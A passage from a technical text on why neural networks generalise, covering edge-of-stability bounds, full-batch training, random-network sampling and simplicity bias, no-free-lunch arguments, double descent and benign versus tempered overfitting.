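The results so far mostly assume small steps. Large steps introduce a further bias because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply. On a quadratic loss with second derivative λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance grows with every step if λ is above 2/η. The loss for the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has a curvature of 5 along the direction of the updates, so training converges for learning rates below 0.4 and diverges above that.

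Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a deep network is trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every step, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. At this "edge of stability", the loss jumps up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a solution can be. In the earlier network with one hidden neuron, the exact fits w = 1, v = 1 and w = 10, v = 0.1 had largest eigenvalues of 4 and about 200. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so training can settle at the first fit but not the second, even though both compute the same function.

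Liang and colleagues study what this limit implies for the function that a two-layer ReLU network learns. Take each neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weights, multiply by a factor that depends on the training inputs, and add up the results. When the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, this sum is at most

1/η − ½ + (R + 1) × sqrt(2 × training loss)

where R is the length of the longest input. At zero training loss, the limit is 9.5 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 99.5 for a learning rate of 0.01, so larger steps do enforce a smaller norm.

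However, the factor is tiny for a neuron that only a few training examples activate, so such a neuron can have large weights while barely making the network less flat. This is how the flat networks described earlier could memorise data on a sphere. A hyperplane can separate any point on the surface of a ball from all the others, but a hyperplane through a point deep inside the ball leaves many examples on both sides.

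Liang and colleagues show how fast the error can shrink, depending on how much data lies near the surface. Suppose the share of the data within ε of the surface is proportional to ε^α, so that a smaller α puts more data near the surface. For inputs with d coordinates, any estimate of the risk that covers every network with a limited sum has an error that shrinks no faster than n^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)). At this rate, with ten coordinates, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data when α = 1 and 2^46 times as much when α = 0.1. The edge of stability therefore constrains training, but it guarantees good generalisation only for data that single neurons cannot easily split into small groups.

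### Training without random batches

A popular explanation for the success of neural networks was that the random noise in SGD steers training towards good solutions. Geiping and colleagues tested this explanation by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. The table gives the validation accuracy as they changed the training procedure step by step. They used random crops and flips throughout.

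| Training procedure | Updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 images per batch | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Ten times as many epochs, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same penalty over smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

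Much of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation, because the first full-batch run made only 300 updates. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient did not close the gap.

The gradient penalty comes from earlier theoretical work, which showed that SGD with a finite learning rate η behaves approximately as if the loss contained an extra term. This term is η/4 times the squared length of the batch gradient, averaged over the batches. Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly, using fixed blocks of images that they never shuffled. The penalty raised accuracy by nearly 2 points at the higher learning rate. Adding it to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, as we would expect if SGD already had the same effect.

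They then removed the remaining randomness, which came from random crops and flips of the images. Without crops and flips, the full-batch method reached 89.2%, compared with 84.3% for SGD with its usual settings and 90.1% for SGD after retuning. With ten fixed altered copies of each image, the full-batch method reached 95.1%.

These results show that random batches are not necessary for good generalisation, at least for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, where the same recipe also worked for several larger networks. But they are not evidence against implicit regularisation in general, because the last 2 points came from explicitly adding a preference that SGD has implicitly, and all the training still used a gradient method.

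### Drawing networks at random

A more radical test is to train without gradients. The 2019 paper *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that the convolutional network VGG13 generalised far better than a linear model when trained with any of eleven gradient methods or two gradient-free ones. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples while deliberately misclassifying five test examples. They then trained networks by "guess and check", drawing all the weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly.

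Chiang and colleagues found that, with very small training sets, training methods that don't use gradients reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They proposed what others call the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that don't. If so, any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

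Sampling random networks until one fits the data is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network matched each of 32 two-category labels with probability one half, independently, it would fit them all about once in 4 billion attempts. Real networks fit structured data more often than this, but the number of attempts needed still rises quickly with the number of examples.

The architecture also matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues hold with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed not to favour simple functions. The volume of weight space that produces a given function therefore depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions. Functions that fit the training data exactly but generalise badly are rare only because few weight settings produce them.

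Later experiments seemed to contradict each other. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, report that Peleg and Hein also used guess and check, with at most 32 training examples, and found that the random networks generalised worse than those from SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular simulation on much larger training sets. They found that typical low-loss networks often matched or outperformed carefully trained ones, although in one example the effect disappeared for wide networks.

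Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They studied convolutional networks trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Each network had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and each weight was either +1 or −1. Guess and check would never finish at this scale, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

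The algorithm takes a random walk through the networks, flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move with probability g/g′, or always if g is larger, where g and g′ are its current estimates for the present and proposed combinations. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, so the walk moves away from common combinations towards rare ones. Once it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates are close to proportional to the true numbers.

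SGD's advantage over a typical exact fit generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits both earlier findings, with the optimiser mattering more when data are scarce and the architecture becoming the main influence as data accumulate. However, the experiments used only small networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 images.

Pakman and colleagues also connect guess and check to the finite-class bound. If a random network fits the training data with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p attempts on average. The penalty is then roughly the same as for a class of 1/p hypotheses, however many weights the network has. It is small only if random networks compute functions like the target fairly often.

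### Simple functions before any training

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2018 that this is the case when the target is simple, because random networks have a strong simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to compute functions that are simple by some stated measure. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea on functions that map seven bits to one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by calculating how far a standard compression method could shorten the ordered list of its 128 outputs.

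The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker and the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20.

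Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by increasing the spread of the initial weights, which makes a network with a tanh activation function chaotic, so that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. At the largest spread they used, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But there were so many complex functions that the network almost always computed one of them.

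They then trained networks of both types with a variant of SGD until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and picking one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks with the stronger bias had much lower test errors than the chaotic ones when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse as the spread of their initial weights increased.

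This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and test error, because the experiment changes the bias while keeping the training method the same. But it does not fully isolate the architecture, because the spread of the initial weights also determines where training starts. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks from random sampling alone. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in the SGD results.

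The match may not extend to the networks people use. Mingard (2025) reports in a later thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that training approximates this kind of sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn new features (internal representations suited to the task). Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD probably adds useful biases of its own. They think simplicity bias helps to explain why large networks generalise at all, but they treat why one good network does better than another as a separate question.

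### Simple in which language?

How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The parity function of seven bits, which outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, takes one short line in most programming languages. In disjunctive normal form, which lists combinations of conditions and outputs 1 if any of them holds, it needs 64 combinations of seven conditions each, because changing any single bit changes the answer.

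Mingard's thesis shows that a simplified network with discrete weights has an exponential bias towards functions with short formulas in disjunctive normal form, and that it cannot learn functions without such formulas. Parity is therefore complex for this network because it has no short formula in this form, even though a short program can compute it.

Kolmogorov complexity depends only to a limited extent on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another through an interpreter, so changing the language adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the function. This constant is negligible for a large dataset, but for a function with only 128 outputs it can easily exceed the differences we want to measure. Practical measures such as compressed length can also miss patterns that a short program would capture.

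### No free lunch, and the data we actually meet

A preference for simplicity cannot help on every problem. Suppose a learner sees the correct binary labels of m out of N inputs. Whatever it predicts for an unseen input, exactly half of the labellings that agree with the training data make that prediction wrong. Its error on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible labellings of the N inputs, is therefore one half, whether it prefers simple functions, complex ones or neither.

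Gerbelot and colleagues state the resulting no-free-lunch theorem for a single distribution. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution for which some rule has a risk of zero, but the algorithm's expected risk is at least

½ − m/(2N)

For the college with 20,000 students and a sample of 10,000, this is 25%, the same as the minimum risk of the memorised birthday table.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and two colleagues dispute the view that the theorem shows every kind of problem needs its own algorithm. The theorem gives equal weight to all labellings, and nearly all of them, like random CIFAR-10 labels, have no short description. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets come overwhelmingly from the compressible minority, and that neural networks also favour low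 Kolmogorov complexity.

As evidence about the data, they report that networks designed for images can also compress datasets from unrelated fields. Their evidence about the models is that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, even with random weights. If both halves of the argument are right, a single flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can do well on many kinds of real problem without contradicting the theorem.

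The description-length bounds imply that a moderate sample is enough to learn any function with a short program. Gerbelot and colleagues point out that the obstacle is computation, because no algorithm can always find the program with the lowest training error among all programs up to a given length. On this view, neural networks are useful partly because gradient descent is a workable but imperfect way to search for simple functions.

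The theorem cannot establish that real data are compressible, which is an empirical claim. A shared preference for simplicity also leaves a lot unexplained. Several simple rules may fit the same training data, and the simplest may be wrong on other data. In the random-label study, the small Inception network was 33 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 test images than the three-layer perceptron, although both fitted the true training labels perfectly. A general bias towards simple functions may explain why both did far better than chance, but the difference between them has to come from something more specific, such as the Inception network's use of the same convolutional filters across the whole image.

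## Why test error can fall again as models grow

According to the bias-variance tradeoff, test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. If the model keeps growing past the interpolation threshold, where it can first fit the training data exactly, its test error often falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

### Thirty years of observations

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data and found that the error peaked where the number of examples equalled the number of features. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very many features, performance improves on either side of this peak. In 2000 Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like the modern ones.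 Support vector machines, which look for the linear classifier with the largest margin, had no peak in his experiments.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern "double descent" and found it in several kinds of model. One was a network with a single hidden layer, in which the incoming weights stayed at their random starting values and training changed only the outgoing weights. When they trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the test error fell and then rose as they added neurons, peaking at 10,000 neurons, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more neurons, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

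Belkin and colleagues also trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits. The network had to fit ten outputs per digit, one for each category, so the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden neurons. Below the threshold, they started each network from the weights of a smaller one, while larger networks started from random weights. This difference could have created a false peak in test error, but the peak remained, with noisier curves, when every network started from random weights.

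Statisticians may have overlooked the pattern because regularisation and early stopping hide it. The peak in test error is also narrow, so an experiment that tries only a few model sizes can miss it.

### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Fitting noisy targets exactly can cause large errors on new inputs. Suppose the correct prediction is always 0, but the training targets contain some noise. Two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and targets 0 and 1. A linear model with two weights fits both exactly only if its weights are (0, 10). The second weight must be 10 because the inputs differ by only 0.1 and the predictions must differ by 1. For a new input of (1, 1), the model then predicts 10 instead of 0.

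Now add a third feature, with values of 0 and 1 for the two examples. Many exact fits are possible, and the smallest is about (0, 0.10, 0.99). For a fresh input of (1, 1, 1), this model predicts about 1.1. It fits the same noise with much smaller weights, so the noise distorts its prediction much less. Gradient descent finds this fit if it starts from zero, as the previous section showed.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate the effect for linear regression with many features. Let γ be d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The features are isotropic, which here means that they are independent of one another with mean zero and variance 1. The true weights have a squared length of r², the noise has variance σ², and the excess risk is the risk minus σ². For large samples, the smallest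 least-squares fit has an excess risk of

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

Below the threshold, the model has no bias because it contains the true function. With normally distributed features, its variance is σ²d/(n − d − 1). This is larger than the earlier σ²d/n because it averages over new inputs, which can vary in directions where the training inputs hardly do. Above the threshold, the same calculation with n and d exchanged gives a variance of σ²n/(d − n − 1).

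The other term above the threshold is the squared bias. The smallest fit is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it can recover only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the space they span. On average, a random n-dimensional subspace of d dimensions contains n/d = 1/γ of a vector's squared length, so the fit misses an average of 1 − 1/γ of the true vector's squared length.

The table gives the results for r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

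| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

Predicting zero for every input would have an excess risk of 5, so the models near the threshold are worse than no model.

### When the larger model wins

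In this example, the excess risk in the second descent falls to a minimum of 3.5 at γ = 1.8, then rises back towards 5. Any model with γ below 0.77 has an excess risk lower than 3.5.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the shrinking norm of the fitted function, since a function with a smaller norm is smoother. In one of their illustrations, a model with 4,000 random features fits ten points with a visibly smoother curve than one with 40. But a smaller norm doesn't always lower the error. In the table, the weights keep shrinking between γ = 2 and γ = 10, but the excess risk rises because the fit misses more of the signal.

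The small model does better here because the formula applies to models that all contain the true function, so extra features add no information. In practice, a small model usually leaves out part of that function. Hastie and colleagues also analyse this case, with each model using only some of the relevant features. The missing signal adds error directly, and it also acts as extra noise when the model fits the rest.

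Suppose the missing share of the signal is (1 + γ)^(−1.5), with r² and σ² as before. The best model below the threshold then has an excess risk of 4.93, at γ = 0.1, and the best model above it has an excess risk of 4.33, at γ = 3.5. The larger model is better, although neither is much better than predicting zero.

Larger models have a clearer advantage when many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. If twenty factors determine the target, a model can estimate them more accurately from a thousand such features than from a hundred, because the measurement noise averages out. For natural choices of the other quantities, Hastie and colleagues find that the risk keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold and is lowest with infinitely many features.

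The scale of the features also matters, but only above the threshold. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit curves with polynomials and vary how quickly the typical size of the polynomials shrinks as their degree rises. Below the threshold this changes nothing, because a feature that is half as large gets twice the weight. Above it, the fit with the smallest weights relies on large features where it can, so shrinking the high-degree polynomials shifts the fit towards low degrees. In their tests on three target functions, the number of parameters needed careful tuning below the threshold and hardly mattered well above it. The scaling still mattered well above the threshold, though a wide range of choices worked.

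### Deep networks and noisy labels

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended these findings to modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) by varying the width of convolutional networks, including ResNet18, and of transformers that translate text. In *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2021), Lafon and Thomas reproduce the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. The test error has a clear peak even though the training used data augmentation.

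With the original CIFAR-10 labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau instead of a peak. The regression formula may explain this, because its term that grows without limit near γ = 1 is proportional to σ², so the peak disappears when there is no noise. But they also found a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, without adding wrong labels. This is possible because whatever a model cannot represent also acts as noise, as in the regression with missing features.

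*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise reports that wrong labels make the peak stronger and shift it towards larger models, presumably because memorising wrong labels takes more parameters. It also reports that deep learning models do not always show a peak at the threshold.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe all these cases using the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which they define as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error close to zero. This depends on the whole procedure, not only on the number of parameters. They propose that when the effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises it lowers the test error. When the two are about equal, such a change may raise or lower the error.

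Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the critical range during a single run. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again as training continues. Weakening the weight decay also raises the effective complexity and produces the same pattern. The proposal organises the observations well, but it does not define "well below" or "well above". Almost any rise in the error could therefore count as part of the critical range, which makes the proposal hard to refute.

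### When more data makes a model worse

If test error peaks where the numbers of parameters and examples are about equal, adding examples can also push a model into the peak. Take a regression with 100 weights and the same r² and σ² as before. With 50 examples, γ is 2 and the excess risk is 3.5. Adding 41 examples triples the excess risk to 10.5. It is still 9.0 with 111 examples, and falls to 1.0 with 200. The model and task stay the same throughout, so the objection that small models always contain the true function does not apply.

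This happens because each new example adds an equation that an exact fit must satisfy. Up to 100 examples, each equation rules out some exact fits, and the rest need larger weights to fit the noise. Beyond 100, no exact fit exists, and least squares starts to average out the noise. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of double descent, in which the number of features stays fixed and the sample grows.

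Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in transformers trained to translate from German to English. Some medium-sized models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Larger training sets generally helped, but they also moved the peak in test error towards larger models, and these medium-sized models were close to the new peak.

### How regularisation removes the peak

The damage near the threshold comes from requiring the closest possible fit to noisy targets. Ridge regression relaxes this requirement by adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared error. For isotropic features, the best choice is λ = σ²γ/r², and the excess risk is then

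σ² × ( sqrt( (1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ ) − (1 − γ + λ) ) / (2λ)

For the model with 100 weights, this gives the following results.

| Examples | γ | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 91 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With the best penalty, the peak in test error disappears and more data always helps. Hastie and colleagues show that, in large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation finds an equally good penalty without requiring the values of r² and σ². This method repeatedly fits the model to all examples but one and tests it on the one left out.

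When features are missing, tuned ridge regression does best near γ = 1, where the unpenalised fit is worst. In the example with hidden factors, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero in very large models, because the many noisy features already have a similar effect.

Early stopping works in much the same way, since it ends training before the weights have grown enough to fit all the noise. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced in deep networks. A clear peak in test error is therefore partly a sign of poor tuning.

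### Counting the parameters a model effectively uses

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the second descent comes from plotting error against the wrong quantity. The clearest example is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the data, and then added more trees. The horizontal axis of their graph therefore measures the number of leaves and then the number of trees, and the second descent starts at the switch. Curth and colleagues show that switching earlier or later moves the peak.

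They find a similar switch in linear regression. Up to the threshold, each new feature gives the model another direction in which to fit the data. Beyond it, the model always fits n directions, and further features only change which ones.

Their alternative is to count effective parameters. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training targets, so noise of variance σ² in the targets gives the prediction a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. In ordinary least squares, averaging this sum over the training inputs and multiplying by n gives the number of parameters. Curth and colleagues do the same calculation but average over fresh inputs. In the isotropic example, this gives nγ/(1 − γ) effective parameters below the threshold and n/(γ − 1) above it.

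With 100 examples, a model with 90 parameters has 900 effective ones, and a model with 1,000 parameters has only 11. Let e be the number of effective parameters per example. Above the threshold, the excess risk for r² = 5 and σ² = 1 is

e + 5/(1 + e)

This is an ordinary U-shaped curve with its minimum at e = 1.24. Adding real parameters lowers e, so the second descent is the classical tradeoff in reverse, in which variance falls and bias rises.

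Counting effective parameters helps show that double descent is compatible with the bias-variance tradeoff. It is less complete as an explanation, because the effective count is the variance in other units. The error must therefore rise with the count once the variance dominates, and we still need the argument about small weights to explain why extra parameters reduce the count. The count also does not apply directly to neural networks, because their predictions are not generally weighted sums of the training targets.

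Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a different count for networks in 2020. The effective dimensionality of a trained network is

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a positive constant. A direction in which the loss curves much more than α adds almost 1, and a nearly flat direction adds almost 0. With α = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 100 and 0.01 give 1.99, so only two of the three directions count.

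Wilson reports that as ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 got wider, their effective dimensionality rose until they could fit the training data, then fell along with the test loss. He suggests that flat solutions take up a growing share of the volume as networks get larger, which makes training more likely to find them. Comparing effective dimensionality makes sense only between networks that fit the training data about equally well, since a network that has learned nothing may also be very flat. Like other measures based on the Hessian, effective dimensionality can also change when we rescale the weights without changing the function the network computes.

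Wilson gives the same explanation for linear regression, but there it needs an extra assumption. If X is the table of training inputs, the Hessian XᵀX has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XXᵀ. A new feature with training values v adds vvᵀ to XXᵀ, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. So if α and the existing features stay the same, the effective dimensionality cannot fall as features are added, even when test error falls.

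### Language models and repeated data

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that the usual regularisation, including early stopping, may prevent it. Another likely reason is that large language models are usually trained on too much text to come near the interpolation threshold.

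Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, provide a way to estimate that threshold. They trained transformers on random bit strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be predicted by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the total number of bits the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Storing the weights with twice the precision raised this only slightly.

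A compute-optimal model with 20 training tokens per parameter and a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token would need another 58 bits per parameter to memorise its text exactly, which is sixteen times the measured capacity. By this rough estimate, a model can interpolate its training text only if it has at most about 1.2 tokens per parameter. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, double descent appeared at about the point where the dataset's information exceeded the model's capacity.

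A model can memorise part of a large dataset when that part is repeated many times. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on mostly unique text but repeated a small part of it many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million, although 90% of the tokens it saw were unique. Performance suffered most at intermediate amounts of repetition. They suggest that the repeated text is then small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

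The issue matters more as developers run short of new text and train for several passes over what they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a small, fixed supply of text with no limit on computing power. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes eventually made the models worse. When they tuned the regularisation, they found that the best weight decay was about thirty times the usual value, and with this tuning the loss fell steadily as the models grew. As in ridge regression, a penalty that suits a small model or a large dataset can be far too weak when there are more parameters relative to the data.

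## When fitting noise does little harm

Double descent does not show whether a model that fits noisy data exactly can also approach the lowest possible risk. In the isotropic regression of the previous section, for example, the excess risk never fell below 3.5 during the second descent.

Researchers call overfitting benign if a model fits its training data exactly, including the noise, but its excess risk still tends to zero as the sample grows.

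### Two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest exact fit. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. After setting aside the k largest, two effective ranks measure how many directions remain:

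r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If one variance dominates the rest, both are close to 1.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. We can call the first k* directions strong and the others weak. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

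σ² × ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to the risk. The term k*/n is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples, and n/R_{k*} is the cost of absorbing the remaining noise in the weak directions. The fit must also preserve the true pattern, which it does if r₀/n is small. Overfitting is therefore benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. In words, there must be far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak ones, the weak ones must have fairly similar variances, and the total variance must be small compared with n times the largest variance.

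The proof assumes that the inputs' components along the principal directions are independent and rarely take extreme values.

### One spectrum that works and three that fail

Suppose we have 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with a variance of 1, and 100,000 weak directions with a variance of 0.0001 each. The weak variances add up to 10, so r₀ is 20 and r₀/n is 0.02. Both r₁₀ and R₁₀ are 100,000. If b is at most 100, k* is 10, and the formula gives σ² × (0.01 + 0.01), or 2% of the noise variance.

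The weak coordinates of each input have a total squared length of about 10. The fit corrects a leftover error e on one training example by adding e/10 times that example's weak coordinates to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by e/10 × 10 = e, as an exact fit requires. A fresh input has unrelated weak coordinates, so the same correction changes its prediction by only about 0.003e. The corrections for all 1,000 examples have random signs and largely cancel, so they change the prediction for a fresh input by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, or 1% of its variance.

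The table compares this spectrum with three others, using large-sample formulas. The sample size is still 1,000, the noise variance is 1, and the true weights have a squared length of 5 and lie in the first ten directions.

| Variances of the directions | Excess risk from noise | Excess risk from lost signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1, and 100,000 of 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 10 of 1, and 2,000 of 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
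| 100,010 of 1 | 0.01 | 4.95 |
| ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on without end | 692 | 0 |

With only 2,000 weak directions, the corrections for different examples interfere with each other. With 100,010 equal directions, the noise does almost no harm, but the important directions have no more variance than the rest, so the fit loses 99% of the signal. When the variances keep halving, r_k is 2 for every k, so k* does not exist. This model has infinitely many parameters, but it must fit much of the noise using directions in which the inputs hardly vary, which requires enormous weights.

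More data can also make overfitting harmful for a spectrum where it was benign with fewer examples. With 50,000 examples, the noise absorbed by the same 100,000 weak directions would add about 1.0 to the risk. For overfitting to stay benign, the number of weak directions has to grow faster than the sample size.

A fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions can also meet the conditions, but only narrowly. Bartlett and colleagues consider a spectrum whose kth direction has variance k^(−α) × ln(k + 1)^(−β), and show that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. If the variances shrink more slowly, their sum is infinite, and if α is above 1, too few weak directions of similar size remain. Bartlett and colleagues regard a very large but finite number of directions as the more typical case. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) adds that changing the variances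 in some directions cannot by itself make benign overfitting harmful unless the number of changed directions is proportional to n.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that many interpolating methods, including ordinary neural networks, show tempered overfitting, in which the risk levels off above the lowest possible value as the sample grows without limit. In benign overfitting, the risk approaches the lowest possible value, and in catastrophic overfitting, it goes to infinity or, for a classifier, to the error rate of random guessing.

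A simple tempered method gives each new case the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the method copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, however many examples it has.

Mallinar and colleagues derived conditions for all three categories in kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training inputs. This is equivalent to linear regression on features, usually infinitely many, whose variances λᵢ depend on the kernel and the data. Without a ridge penalty, if λᵢ shrinks like i^(−α) with α above 1, the risk tends to ασ², so the excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ² and overfitting is tempered. If λᵢ shrinks much faster than any power of i, overfitting is catastrophic.

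For the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance, α is 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional data. The predicted excess risk is therefore σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. For inputs on a sphere, the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks has the same α. The Gaussian kernel is smoother, its λᵢ shrink much faster, and it overfits catastrophically.

The derivation replaces the features with random normal variables, an approximation that Mallinar and colleagues say needs checking for each kernel. In one dimension we can check it by hand for the Laplace kernel, which then approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points. The noise in such a prediction has an average variance of ⅔σ² across positions between the two points, whereas the formula gives σ², so the formula gets the category right but only approximates the size of the excess risk.

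| Category | Methods |
|---|---|
| Benign | Kernel regression with a fixed ridge penalty; networks with early stopping; a vote among nearest neighbours whose number grows slowly with n |
| Tempered | Networks trained to interpolation; the Laplace kernel without a penalty; the single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | The Gaussian kernel without a penalty; regression at the double-descent peak |

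The benign methods listed here do not interpolate, so they avoid harm by leaving some of the noise unfitted.

### The measured cost of wrong labels

The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels, trained networks until they fitted every label, and tested them on clean labels. In one experiment, they trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. As the training set grew, the test error settled at a level that was higher when more labels were flipped. Across their classification tasks, each percentage point of flipped labels eventually seemed to add about one point of test error, as it does for the nearest-neighbour method. Mallinar and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this ratio.

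A three-layer network trained with slightly noisy labels still made errors at large sample sizes, even on the very easy task of learning that every point on a sphere belongs to the same class.

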